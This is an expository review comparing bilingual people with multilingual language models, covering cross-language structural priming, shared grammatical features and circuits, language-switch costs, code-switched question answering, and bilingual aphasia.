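Hartsuiker, Pickering and Veltkamp (2004), in *Is Syntax Separate or Shared Between Languages?*, tested whether grammar carries over from one language to another, using 24 Spanish–English bilinguals and 128 prime sentences. Participants described cards to each other in a game, and a person who had just heard a Spanish sentence described the next card in English. They used English passives considerably more often after Spanish passives than after other Spanish sentences. In later studies with other languages, passive primes raised the share of English passives by between 6 percentage points (Mandarin) and 34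 (Dutch).

Hartsuiker and colleagues explained the result with a shared-syntax account, in which the verbs "perseguir" and "chase" have separate entries in the mental lexicon but connect to the same concept of chasing and the same unit for the passive. A Spanish passive activates this unit, which stays partly active when the speaker starts an English sentence. On this account, two languages share a construction only if they form it in the same way.

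Two separate patterns with a strong link between them could produce the same effect, because activation would pass along the link. *Structural priming in bilinguals* (van Gompel and Arai, 2017), a review of this research, concludes that constructions identical in both languages probably have a single representation. The results are less clear for constructions that are only similar, and a link may be enough to explain them.

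Sharing may also develop gradually. A beginner could start with a separate pattern for English passives that connects to the Spanish one, or merges with it, as her English improves. In 2013, Bernolet, Hartsuiker and Pickering tested Dutch–English bilinguals on two ways of expressing possession, "the nun's egg" and "the egg of the nun". Priming between the languages was stronger in people who knew their second language better, as expected if sharing develops gradually.

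### What exactly carries over?

Unlike an active sentence, an English passive mentions the patient (the person or thing acted on) before the agent and makes the patient the grammatical subject. Garcia, Roeser and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing apart the impact of different forms of overlap*, used Tagalog and Indonesian to separate these properties. In Tagalog, the verb comes first and its form determines whether the agent or the patient is the subject, but either noun can come first after the verb regardless of which is the subject. Indonesian passives put the subject before the verb, as English ones do.

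Participants read a sentence, such as one about a goat tickling a horse, and judged whether it matched a picture. They then described in English a new picture of the same action. The three experiments had 59, 57 and 52 participants.

| Prime language | What patient-first primes shared with English passives | English passives after agent-first primes | English passives after patient-first primes |
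|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | patient before agent | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Tagalog | patient before agent, patient as subject | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| Indonesian | both of these, and the position of the verb | 4.3% | 43% |

The first difference was too small to distinguish from no effect. The second was more reliable, which counts against the view that a different word order blocks priming altogether. But the effect was much larger when the verb was also in the same position.

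The Indonesian speakers also responded more strongly to English primes, which raised their use of passives by 65.5 percentage points, compared with 33 and 31.3 in the Tagalog groups. As a share of the priming effect within English, the effects of the three kinds of prime were about 7%, 20% and 59%, so their order stays the same. But word order may not be the only cause. Indonesian passives are common, and the primes marked the agent with "oleh", much as English uses "by". The prime and target also showed the same action, which usually increases structural priming.

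### Running the test on a model

Researchers can give a model the same sentences. They enter a Spanish prime, followed by an English target, and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the target. They do this for an active and a passive version of the target, and then calculate the passive's share of the two probabilities:

share(passive | prime) = P(passive | prime) / [ P(passive | prime) + P(active | prime) ]

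Suppose that the targets are "The dog bites the man" and "The man is bitten by the dog". The probabilities below are invented, and real ones are far smaller:

| Spanish prime | P(active target) | P(passive target) | Passive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "El taxi persigue el camión" (active) | 0.008 | 0.002 | 20% |
| "El camión es perseguido por el taxi" (passive) | 0.006 | 0.003 | 33% |

The priming effect is the difference between the shares, which is 13 percentage points. The model still prefers the active sentence after both primes, as people usually do. Using shares removes any change that affects both targets equally, such as when one prime makes every sentence about dogs less likely.

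Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, were the first to test transformers for structural priming between languages. They repeated eight human experiments on seven models with 564 million to 13 billion parameters, and also ran four of the experiments in the reverse direction. Most of the models showed a reliable effect in 8 of these 12 tests. Priming between Dutch and English was consistent in both directions. Priming between German and English was weak, as it had been in people. Priming from Polish and Greek into English was more reliable than priming from English into those languages.

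Two of the models had no Greek in their training data, so they served as an accidental control. As expected, Greek primes had no effect on their English, but both models showed priming from one Greek sentence to another. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the models were only predicting that words would recur, since every Greek passive in the test contained "από" ("by"). Testing within Greek alone would therefore have wrongly indicated that these models had learned Greek grammar.

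The researchers also considered an explanation that needs no shared grammar. Sentences of the same type tend to occur close together in text. If some of the training text switches between languages, a model could learn that English passives often follow Spanish ones, even if it represents the two constructions separately.

### Models that learn English first or second

In human experiments, priming is usually stronger from the first language to the second than the other way round. But the second language is nearly always English, because researchers often recruit students in countries such as the Netherlands. The cause could therefore be the order in which people learned the languages or something about English.

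To separate the two, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, trained 16 small models with 124 million parameters each. Every model learned English and one of Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. English was the first language (L1) in half the models and the second (L2) in the other half. The models trained only on the L1 for the first half of training, then on either an equal mixture of both languages or the L2 alone.

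Priming was stronger when the target was in English, whether English was the L1 or the L2. The researchers controlled the amount of training text, so it can't explain this difference. They suggest that a prime's word order has more influence on an English target because word order matters more in English than in languages such as Polish and Greek, which use word endings to show who did what to whom.

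Arnett and colleagues propose that the asymmetry in people may have the same cause. This could be tested with native English speakers who are fluent in Dutch. Their priming should be stronger from English to Dutch if the order of learning matters, and from Dutch to English if English targets are easier to prime. The model results make the second prediction more plausible, but the experiment is still needed. Arnett and colleagues acknowledge that their Dutch text probably contained some English, which may have strengthened priming into English.

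The effects were generally more robust for Dutch and Spanish than for Polish and Greek. Arnett and colleagues attribute this to how similar the languages are to English. Greek, for example, marks the passive with a verb ending instead of an auxiliary like "is", and it shares almost no tokens with English because of its alphabet. But Dutch was tested on other constructions and the other three languages on passives, so the choice of construction could also explain why Dutch differed from Polish and Greek. One result among the passives also went against the pattern, as English primes had a reliable effect on Greek targets but not on Spanish ones in the models trained on a mixture.

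The researchers saved copies of the models throughout training, which let them see when priming began. No model showed priming before it was trained on the L2. In the model trained on English and then on a mixture of English and Dutch, priming appeared after about 4.9 million tokens of Dutch, less than 1% of the way through the second half of training. That is little training for a model, though several million words is a lot for a person learning a language. The result is compatible with the gradual account, because priming in the Dutch–English model trained on a mixture appeared at the same time as its score jumped on a test of English grammar.

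The models that received only the L2 in the second half of training largely forgot their L1, and their surprisal on L1 text rose sharply. But L1 sentences still primed L2 sentences in all the Dutch and Spanish models. This makes it less likely that the priming was learned from mixed-language text. Each training sequence was in one language and the two languages came at different times, so, apart from stray foreign text, the models had no chance to learn that an English passive tends to follow a Spanish one.

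*Beetle* (2026) repeated the Dutch–English test of possessives on newer models, some trained on about as much text as a person might encounter. Priming appeared with every training order, although in one model it was only marginally reliable.

### Features and circuits for grammar

Priming shows that a prime affects the output, but not which parts of the model are responsible. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for the features responsible in a middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They trained a probe for each combination of language and grammatical property, such as one that predicted whether a Spanish sentence contained a plural, and identified the 32 features with the most influence on each probe.

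Across 23 languages, the lists for the same property overlapped by up to 50%. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so at 50% two lists share about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

Brinkmann and colleagues next removed every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages. The average accuracy of the Llama 3 probes fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the quarter of them that mattered in the most languages reduced it to 64%, so a fairly small set of features accounted for most of the drop.

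A probe may rely on information that the model itself does not use, so the researchers also changed the features while the models translated sentences. They could alter the number, gender or tense of the output with few side effects. They trained the autoencoders on mostly English text, so the autoencoders may have missed features that occur only in other languages, though the researchers checked that the autoencoders could rebuild hidden states from those languages well.

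In *The Same but Different* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues studied circuits, groups of components that perform a task together. Given "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work on English had found a circuit for this task consisting of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. Some heads detect that "Susan" occurs twice, others stop the model from attending to that name, and a third group copies the other name.

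BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, used largely the same attention heads for the English and Chinese versions of the task. The correlation between how often each head was active in the two languages was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one, both in English.

Zhang and colleagues then tested an English-only and a Chinese-only model and found similar circuits in both. Two models that have never exchanged information can evidently arrive at the same method. Similar processing in two languages therefore does not prove that they share a representation, although in BLOOM the languages did use the same heads. Priming is a stricter test, because a Chinese sentence can influence an English one only if the two languages share some part or are linked.

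The names task is also not a very demanding test of grammar, since a model can solve it by noticing which name is repeated. Zhang and colleagues' other task involved the past tense, which English marks on the verb ("walked") and Chinese does not. In a small Qwen model, a head that copies the verb was active in both languages, but a head that promotes past-tense forms was often active only in English. Feed-forward networks, the other main component of each layer, also helped add the English ending. The model seems to use shared parts for both languages and extra parts for what only English requires.

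*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined how models make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "she walks" and "they walk", in 29 languages. The circuits that do this overlapped only partly across languages, and they overlapped most between languages that mark agreement on the verb. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) likewise found more sharing between languages with similar grammar, while the amount of training text made little difference. The paper proposes testing whether the same language pairs show stronger priming in bilingual people.

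### Do priming and the internal evidence agree?

Both kinds of evidence suggest that models share some grammar between languages, and share more when the languages form a construction in the same way. Garcia and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in people in their work on Tagalog and Indonesian.

But the studies that agree measured different things. The priming experiments used passives, possessives and sentences such as "the chef gives the swimmer a hat". Brinkmann and colleagues studied number, gender and tense, in models more than 60 times the size of Arnett and colleagues'. A model with one feature for plurals in many languages may not have one for passives, because a plural means much the same in every language, whereas passives are formed differently from one language to another.

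Researchers could combine the methods in one model by finding features that respond to passives in both Spanish and English, removing them while the model reads the Spanish prime, and measuring the priming again. Removing equally influential tense features would serve as a control. The same approach could help distinguish one shared pattern from two linked ones, which is difficult in people. If there is only one pattern, any removal that stops Spanish passives from priming English ones should also weaken priming within each language. If there are two, researchers should be able to cut the link between them without weakening priming within either language.

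### What a priming effect can and cannot show

Structural priming experiments are unusually easy to adapt from people to models. Researchers can give both the same primes and measure how often, or how strongly, each favors one sentence type over another. The main difference is that people describe a picture in their own words, while a model scores two finished sentences. Michaelov and colleagues therefore compared the direction of the effects in people and models, not their size.

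The interpretation is harder to transfer, because a prime can influence the order of ideas as well as the grammar. Garcia and colleagues describe an experiment by Salamoura and Williams in which Greek sentences like "The president provided the winner with the medal" made people more likely to use the English pattern "gave the winner the medal". The two patterns have different grammar, but both mention the recipient first. A similar control for a model could use the Spanish sentence "Al ladrón lo persigue el policía" ("The police officer is chasing the thief"), which is active but mentions the thief first. If this sentence made English passives as likely as a Spanish passive did, the effect would come from the order of the participants, not the passive.

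Individual words may also contribute to the priming, even when none are repeated. Spanish "por" often translates as "by", so it could make "by" more probable in the English target. The other constructions in these tests have the same weakness, since one version of each contains a preposition such as "to" or "of". Schut and colleagues found that English equivalents of prepositions seldom appear in the middle layers of Llama 3.1, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation. A direct test, though, would need primes that contain "por" but are not passive, such as a sentence about walking through a park.

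Like Dumas and colleagues' averaged concepts, clear evidence of shared grammar would not show that English is a pivot. Nor do the stronger effects on English targets, because Arnett and colleagues found them even in models that had learned English second and from less text. Testing a model trained only on Dutch and Spanish would be more informative. If Dutch passives primed Spanish ones as strongly in that model as in one also trained on English, the effect would not depend on English.

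## The cost of switching languages

Hearing a passive sentence in Spanish can make it easier for a bilingual person to produce one in English straight afterwards. But a person who has just spoken Spanish can be slower to name the next object in English. Psychologists call this extra time a switch cost, and they have used it to study how bilingual people keep one language from intruding while they speak the other. Language models also switch languages, sometimes mid-sentence, but they have no reaction time to measure.

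### Paying more to return to the stronger language

In *Bilingual Language Switching in Naming*, Meuter and Allport (1999) had bilinguals name numerals in their first or second language, in an unpredictable order. An English speaker who knew French might have to say "five", "eight" and then "sept". Participants answered more slowly on switch trials, when the language differed from the one before, than on repeat trials. They were also slower when switching into their first language than when switching into their second, even though the first was their stronger language.

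The psychologist David Green's inhibitory control model (1998) explains this asymmetry. As Liu, Chaouch-Orozco and Sperlich (2026) describe it in *Differential adaptation of bilingual language control to cognitive load*, a picture or numeral activates words in both languages, and the speaker suppresses the word from the wrong one. The more active that word is, the more strongly the speaker has to suppress it. An English speaker has to suppress "seven" strongly to say "sept", but has to suppress "sept" only a little to say "seven". Some of the suppression lasts into the next trial, so English takes longer to recover.

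In 2004, Albert Costa and Mikel Santesteban reported that highly proficient Spanish–Catalan bilinguals had similar switch costs in both directions, even when they switched between their dominant language and English, which they knew much less well. Green's model predicts a clear asymmetry when one language is that much weaker. Costa's explanation was that people who are fluent in two languages learn to select only among words of the intended language, so they don't need to suppress the other, according to *Assessing the Evidence for Asymmetrical Switch Costs and Reversed Language Dominance Effects* (Gade, Declerck and colleagues, 2021). But other researchers have found symmetrical costs even in learners with a clearly dominant native language, and some have found larger costs for switching into the weaker language.

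Even a reliable asymmetry would not prove inhibition, because leftover activation could produce it too. Suppose a speaker's English words have an activation of 10 and the French ones 6, and French needs a lead of 2 before the speaker can say "sept". The speaker could suppress English by 6, to 4, or raise French by 6, to 12. If half of the adjustment remains on the next trial, English leads by 7 to 6 in the first case and by 10 to 9 in the second. Either way its lead is 1 instead of the usual 4, so returning to English is equally hard. Speaking English requires no comparable adjustment that could carry over to the next trial, because English already has its lead.

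Experiments with three languages distinguish the two explanations better. Gade and colleagues describe studies that compare the last trial in the sequences L1–L2–L1 and L3–L2–L1. Both trials are switches from L2 into L1, but the speaker has used L1 more recently in the first sequence. If only activation lingered, that recent use should make the response faster. People are slower in the first sequence, which is expected if they suppressed L1 when they switched to L2 and the suppression had not yet worn off.

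Switching costs can't come only from deciding which language to use, because they also arise when speakers have no decision to make. In *Asymmetrical switch costs in bilingual language production induced by reading words*, French speakers knew in advance which language they would speak, and no coloured cue told them to change. They still named pictures in French more slowly after reading an English word than after reading a French one. When they named pictures in English, the language of the word they had read made no difference.

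### A reliable cost and a doubtful asymmetry

Gade and colleagues combined 73 published studies, which contained 239 separate experimental conditions. They modelled the average naming time in each condition as

time = b₀ + b₁D + b₂T + b₃DT

where D is −1 for the dominant language and 1 for the weaker one, and T is −1 for repeat trials and 1 for switch trials. Moving from a repeat trial to a switch trial changes T by 2, so the average switch cost is 2b₂. Their estimate of b₂ was 27.13, which gives a cost of about 54 milliseconds, and the 95% interval excluded zero by a wide margin.

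The asymmetry is the cost of switching into the dominant language minus the cost of switching into the weaker one, or −4b₃. The estimate for b₃ was −3.0, so the estimated cost was about 12 milliseconds higher for the dominant language. But the interval for this difference runs from about −11 to 34 milliseconds, and a model without the asymmetry described the data equally well.

The asymmetry remained uncertain when Gade and colleagues included only experiments with cues. It was also uncertain when they included only experiments that gave people almost no time to prepare, where earlier reviewers had expected it to be clearest. It did not depend on how balanced people's two languages were, although most studies had measured balance by asking the participants. The results are compatible with a difference of 30 milliseconds, so they do not show that the two costs are equal. However, an asymmetry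 in a single experiment is weak evidence for inhibition. Gade and colleagues think that the experiments with three languages provide better evidence.

### When people choose for themselves

Blanco-Elorrieta and Pylkkänen (2017), in *Bilingual Language Switching in the Laboratory versus in the Wild*, tested 19 Arabic–English bilinguals in three situations that varied in how natural they were. In the first, participants named pictures in the language indicated by an artificial cue, a coloured square. In the second, they saw a photograph of someone who spoke only Arabic or only English, and used that person's language. In the third, the person in the photograph spoke both languages, so participants could use either.

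Participants took 1,159 milliseconds on average with the squares, 1,140 with the monolingual partners and 1,094 with the bilingual ones. The switch cost was statistically reliable only with the squares. Participants changed language on almost half of the free trials, so a lack of switches can't explain the result. However, times differed in the same direction with both kinds of partner, and a study of 19 people could easily miss a small switch cost.

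Blanco-Elorrieta and Pylkkänen also recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. When participants heard single words, a change of language increased activity in frontal regions that researchers associate with control. When they listened to clips from a real conversation with 70 switches, the switches increased activity in the auditory cortex but not in those frontal regions.

Liu, Chaouch-Orozco and Sperlich compared forced and free switching in a larger group, 78 Chinese–English bilinguals. In one part of the experiment, participants could use only one language. In another, a red or blue frame showed which language to use. In a third, they could name each picture in whichever language came to mind first, as long as they used both. The times are in milliseconds:

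| | Chinese (L1) | English (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| Only one language allowed | 783 | 826 |
| Free choice, same language as before | 757 | 722 |
| Free choice, change of language | 805 | 761 |
| Cued, same language as before | 939 | 828 |
| Cued, change of language | 1,041 | 915 |

When cues set the language, switching slowed participants by 102 milliseconds into Chinese and 87 into English, but when they chose freely, it slowed them by only 48 and 39. Participants also named pictures in English faster when they had freely switched into it than when English was the only language allowed, probably because they had used English mainly for pictures whose English names came quickly. Free and forced switches therefore involve different words, which may explain part of the advantage of free switching.

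Free switching may still take effort. In *Dual-tasking while using two languages*, participants named pictures while also distinguishing between tones. They responded to the tones more slowly when they switched languages, and the slowdown was about the same whether the language was cued or freely chosen. Yet in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, listening for a tone hardly changed the delay from cued switching, which rose from 102 to 112 milliseconds for Chinese and from 87 to 98 for English. If switching and listening competed for the same limited attention, one would expect a larger increase.

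Green and Jubin Abutalebi later proposed that bilingual people control their languages differently depending on the situation. Someone who speaks Arabic to one colleague and English to another has to keep the languages apart. In a community where people mix languages within sentences (dense code-switching), speakers can leave both languages active and use whichever word comes to mind first. Green and Li Wei similarly distinguished competitive control, which keeps one language out, from cooperative control, which lets material from both into a sentence.

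People under cooperative control don't switch languages at random. Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Code-Switching and Syntax*, built a system that used only the grammar of sentences, not their words. It distinguished real code-switched sentences from slightly altered versions as accurately as bilingual people did. When a coloured frame signals which language to use, people may have to switch at a point where no speaker would have chosen to.

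### Substitutes for reaction time

A standard transformer applies the same number of layers to every token. The largest Llama 2 model uses all 80 whether it is about to write "eight" after "five" or after "sept". One token may take longer than another because of the hardware or the length of the text, but not because the model needed more steps to find the word. Researchers therefore have to use a measure other than time, and the most obvious one is surprisal.

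Suppose that an English text has made a flower the obvious thing to mention next. A model gives "flower" a probability of 1/2 and the French "fleur" a probability of 1/16. Their surprisals are 1 bit and 4 bits, so changing language seems to cost 3 bits. But the model could find both words equally easy and still give these probabilities, as becomes clear when the choice of language is separated from the choice of word:

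P(fleur) = P(next word is French) × P(fleur | next word is French)

Let the probability of a French word be 1/9 and that of an English word 8/9, and let the right word have a probability of 9/16 within each language. Then

P(flower) = 8/9 × 9/16 = 1/2

P(fleur) = 1/9 × 9/16 = 1/16

All 3 bits come from the eight-to-one odds against changing language. These odds may only reflect how rarely writers in the training text switched at similar points. Researchers could estimate the two parts by adding up the probabilities of all French words, but the estimate would be approximate because some tokens belong to both languages.

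An asymmetry in surprisal could also come from the training text. Chinese writers probably insert English words more often than English writers insert Chinese ones, so a model may assign lower surprisal to a switch into English than to a switch into Chinese. Inhibition would produce the opposite pattern in an English-dominant speaker, who would find it harder to switch back into English than into Chinese.

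A fairer comparison uses two sentences that both contain a switch. In *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) collected up to 1,000 real code-switched sentences for each of 11 language pairs and compared each sentence with a slightly altered version. Bilingual people preferred the real sentences, and larger models more consistently gave them a higher probability than the altered ones. The test shows whether a model has learned how people switch, but it does not measure the cost of switching.

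Another substitute for time is the layer at which the right answer first appears in the logit lens's readings. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions about short passages. The readings were most accurate at around layer 19 when everything was in English, at around layer 31 when the text was in both English and another language, and only at the final layer when it was in the other language alone. The earlier peak in English does not necessarily mean that the model reached its answers sooner.

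The model still ran all its remaining layers, however, so an early answer did not reduce the computation. Individual answers may also have first become readable at a different layer from the one with the highest accuracy. Because the answers were digits, the lens's bias towards English words matters little here, but the lens may still have missed answers that were present earlier. The layer of highest accuracy is therefore better understood as a position in the calculation than as a time.

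The length of a reasoning trace is closer to thinking time, because each additional token requires another pass through the layers. But the same thought can take more tokens in one language than in another. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "undefined", which is one token in the model studied, while two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each. A trace can also continue well past the answer, as Nemotron-32B's often did.

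Researchers can measure accuracy in both people and models. In a study by Liu, Chaouch-Orozco and Sperlich, participants made errors on 16.3% of cued switches into Chinese, compared with 10.0% of repeat trials. For models, researchers usually compare accuracy on questions in one language with accuracy on the same questions in a mix of languages.

### Questions in two languages at once

In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) mixed English factual questions with 12 other languages, four of which they wrote in both their own script and Latin letters. Across 11 models, performance was about 11% lower on average than on the English originals. GPT-4.1's score fell from 40.1 to 36.8, while the small Qwen3 4B's score hardly changed.

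The loss may not come from switching itself. If a model knows Bengali less well than English, replacing some English words with Bengali ones makes a question harder even if switching has no effect. Winata and colleagues also found that models did better on more densely mixed questions, the opposite of what one would expect if every switch made a question harder.

Results in *Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) make it possible to separate the two effects. Mohamed and colleagues replaced nouns in English test questions with nouns from another language, and also put English nouns into questions in that language. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of questions for English and Arabic:

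| | All English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic with English nouns | All Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 54% | 47% | 45% | 37% |
| Qwen 3B | 56% | 49% | 48% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% | 48% | 35% |
| ALLaM 7B | 58% | 55% | 52% | 51% |

Arabic words lowered accuracy in English questions, and English words raised it in Arabic ones. To estimate the cost of mixing itself, one can subtract the average of the two mixed versions from the average of the two single-language versions, since both averages contain equal shares of English and Arabic:

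mixing cost = (all English + all Arabic)/2 − (two mixed versions)/2

For Mistral this is 46% − 47.5%, a gain of 1.5 points. The other three models range from a gain of half a point to a loss of one point. With German or French in place of Arabic, the same four models lose between half a point and 2.5 points. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the effects of the nouns and the surrounding text simply add together. But it suggests that these models lose accuracy mainly from reading words in a weaker language, and very little from switching between languages.

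Mohamed and colleagues had also expected random replacements to do more harm than replacing nouns in grammatically suitable places, but the losses were similar. Larger models may assign higher probabilities to natural switches, as Sterner and Teufel found, but unnatural switches did not make these questions noticeably harder to answer than natural ones did.

The size of the loss also depends on what counts as a failure. The speech-recognition benchmark *CoSE-E* (2026) compares recordings that mix languages with recordings in one language. Mixing caused significantly more errors in 63% of comparisons when transcripts were judged on exact words, in 50% when they were judged on meaning, and in 15% when they were judged on whether an automated assistant would still respond correctly.

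Mitra and Agrawal tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on questions in nine languages, giving the models the original text, a full English translation or both. On questions about passages in Urdu and Yoruba, the languages with the least training text, Qwen answered 46% correctly in the original language, 85% in English and 82% with both. On harder exam questions, having both versions worked best, with scores of 29%, 36% and 45%.

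Llama's results on the passages are hard to interpret. The benchmark contains the same questions in every language, so the English translations should be about equally easy whichever language they replace. Llama answered 82% of the English questions correctly for the group that included French and Spanish, but only 44% for Urdu and Yoruba. Qwen's accuracy in English was similar for all the groups, as expected.

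Mitra and Agrawal classify a question as a case of "bilingual interference" if a model answers it correctly in English but wrongly when given the English and second-language versions together. The term suggests that the two languages compete, but some answers would change after any change to the prompt. Giving the model the English text twice, or with an English paraphrase, would show how much of the effect comes from the second language rather than from the extra text.

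### Free and enforced mixing in reasoning

Reasoning models also mix languages without being asked. Li and colleagues tested QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese–English model, on 500 mathematics problems. It mixed languages on 77.4% of the problems when they were in Chinese, averaging about seven switches per problem, but on only 0.6% when they were in English. It often used an English technical term, such as "polynomial long division", in a Chinese sentence. When it got stuck, it sometimes switched entirely to English, but often still didn't solve the problem.

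The habit seems to have grown during reinforcement learning. The original model, Qwen2.5-32B, mixed languages on 14.8% of the Chinese problems, and a version trained to follow instructions did so on 8.8%. The rewards in reinforcement learning usually don't depend on the language of the reasoning steps. In another model, Li and colleagues found that mixing increased during reinforcement learning and that mixed-language traces were correct more often than single-language ones. But QwQ-32B-Preview also went through other kinds of training, so its high rate may have several causes.

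To test whether mixing languages helps, the researchers removed English words from the tokens that the model could choose at each step, but left mathematical notation alone. Accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 problems out of 500. However, the model did better on questions from the Chinese university entrance examination when it could write only Chinese. Questions of this kind are probably much more common in Chinese texts than in English ones, so switching to English may have made it harder for the model to use what it had learned from them.

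Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may reduce accuracy. If the model was about to write "undefined", the restriction forced it to use a less probable continuation, and banning some common Chinese words might do similar harm. The examination result shows only that the restriction is not always harmful. A useful control would ban Chinese words that the model uses about as often as it uses English ones, so that it would have to use Chinese synonyms.

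They also tested individual switches by comparing the final answer with and without a switch at the same point. They then trained a small network to predict from the hidden states which switches would help, and used it to block some switches and force others. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the mathematics problems and 2.9 on the examination questions, but these gains varied considerably between five ways of dividing the data, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points. On the examination questions, two thirds of the interventions encouraged English, even though writing only in Chinese had worked better than the model's own mixing. This suggests the position of a switch matters more than the amount of mixing.

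The comparison with people is closest here. Liu, Chaouch-Orozco and Sperlich's participants took 826 milliseconds to name pictures in English when required to, but 732 on average when they could choose the language. QwQ-32B-Preview solved more mathematics problems when it could use either language than when it was limited to one. In both cases, forbidding the other language may remove the most accessible word. Researchers could test the similarity further by forcing the model to switch at random points, as often as it switches by itself. If forced switches reduced accuracy and free ones did not, the model would resemble people in its results, though not necessarily in how it produces them.

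### Choosing a language and finding a word

Green's model separates the intention to speak French from the retrieval of "sept", and there is good evidence for a similar separation in language models. In Dumas and colleagues' patching experiments, Llama 2 determined the output language before the concept. When Tamo and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B instructions in English and exam questions in another language, its accuracy rose from 52% to 60.5%, but the share of its responses in the language of the question fell from 45% to 8%. Replying in English to English instructions is not clearly a mistake, but the results show that accuracy and use of the question's language can move in opposite directions.

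Tamo and colleagues then trained only the last few layers, which contain 3% to 5% of the parameters. The model used the requested language more than 98% of the time and answered the questions as well as before. Training the whole model gave almost the same result. Training the last layers is therefore enough to correct the choice of language, but other layers may normally contribute to it too.

The first word after a switch strongly influences what follows because it becomes part of the model's input. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) examined cases where Llama 3 8B drifted into the wrong language. Replacing only the first wrong token with one from a more multilingual version of the model greatly reduced the problem. A person's switch cost also falls on the first word, but if Green is right, this is because the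 person has to overcome suppression left from the previous trial.

Inferring such suppression from a model's probabilities would be misleading. Because the probabilities must add up to one, raising one word's score lowers the probabilities of the others even if their scores stay the same. Suppose that "flower" and "fleur" both have a score of 2, so that each has half of their combined probability. If a French sentence raises the score of "fleur" to 5, the share of "flower" falls to about 5%, although nothing has inhibited it and its score is still 2. A gap in surprisal can't show effort either, because the model performs the same calculation for both words.

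A version of Meuter and Allport's experiment could look for inhibition more directly. Researchers would give a model a list of numerals with the language stated before each one, and compare its response to "English: 8" after an English line and after a French one. Stating the language should reduce the effect of switching being rare in ordinary text. Researchers would record both the probability of "eight" and its score relative to the scores of unrelated words. If that relative score were lower after a French line, they could look for the part of the model that lowered it and check whether removing that part made it easier to return to English.

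## Losing one language after brain damage, and removing neurons from a model

Changing language slows a healthy bilingual person by a fraction of a second, but brain damage can take away the use of a whole language. In *Stroke or No Stroke*, Gray, Ernst and colleagues (2021) describe a 93-year-old man from Louisiana who suddenly could not speak English. He still understood English and spoke fluent French, which he had learned after his native Creole. When the hospital staff asked him to repeat "house", he said "maison". His English began to return within about an hour, so the doctors suspected a brief interruption of the blood supply to his brain.

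He had clearly not lost English altogether, because he understood the word and translated it. Other patients cannot use one of their languages for years, and it is harder to tell whether they have lost the knowledge or just can't access it. The same problem arises when a language model stops writing French after researchers disable part of it.

### Which language survives

Aphasia affects bilingual people in several ways. The neurolinguist Michel Paradis classified 132 cases published between 1990 and 1999, and Kuzmina, Goral and colleagues (2019), in *What Influences Language Impairment in Bilingual Aphasia?*, give his figures:

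| Pattern | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | both languages suffer similarly and recover at the same rate | 81 (61%) |
| Differential | one language suffers more, relative to how well the person knew it | 24 (18%) |
| Blended | the person systematically mixes the languages | 12 (9%) |
| Selective | at least one language does not return | 9 (7%) |
| Successive | one language returns only after the other has recovered as far as it will | 6 (5%) |

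In another pattern, called antagonistic recovery, one language gets worse as the other improves. The percentages may not apply to bilingual people in general, because 99 of the 132 cases came from two studies whose participants had learned two closely related languages early in life, Spanish and either Catalan or Galician.

In the nineteenth century, Théodule Ribot and Albert Pitres each proposed a rule for predicting which language will survive brain damage. Ribot's rule predicts that it will be the first language. According to *Broca's biases in modern aphasiology*, he reasoned that recent memories are less consolidated and so more vulnerable. Pitres's rule predicts that it will be the language the person used most before the injury. For many people these are the same language, so the predictions differ only for someone such as an emigrant who has come to use a second language more.

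Some patients contradict both rules. *Neurolinguistic and follow-up study of an unusual pattern of recovery* (Aglioti, Beltramello and colleagues, 1996) describes E.M., whose first and most used language was Venetian. After a stroke she had much more trouble speaking Venetian than Italian, and this remained so for almost five years. She also found it harder to translate into Venetian than into Italian, the reverse of what healthy people find.

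Kuzmina and colleagues looked for a general tendency in 65 studies of aphasia after a stroke. For each of 119 people, they divided accuracy in the L1 by accuracy in the L2:

| Group | People | L1 accuracy ÷ L2 accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 119 | 1.10 | 1.05–1.15 |
| Learned the L2 before age 7 | 44 | 1.00 | 0.93–1.07 |
| Learned the L2 at 7 or later | 75 | 1.16 | 1.10–1.23 |
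| Had used the L1 more | 27 | 1.19 | 1.09–1.30 |
| Had used both equally | 52 | 1.09 | 1.02–1.16 |
| Had used the L2 more | 24 | 0.95 | 0.87–1.04 |

A ratio of 1.10 means someone who gets 50 of 100 items right in their L2 would get about 55 right in their L1. Ribot's rule fits the later learners. Pitres's rule has some support among early learners, since the 13 who had used their L2 more did better in it, with a ratio of 0.86. Whether the two languages belonged to the same family made no detectable difference. The researchers chose the dividing line at age seven after looking at the results, which may exaggerate the contrast between early and late learners.

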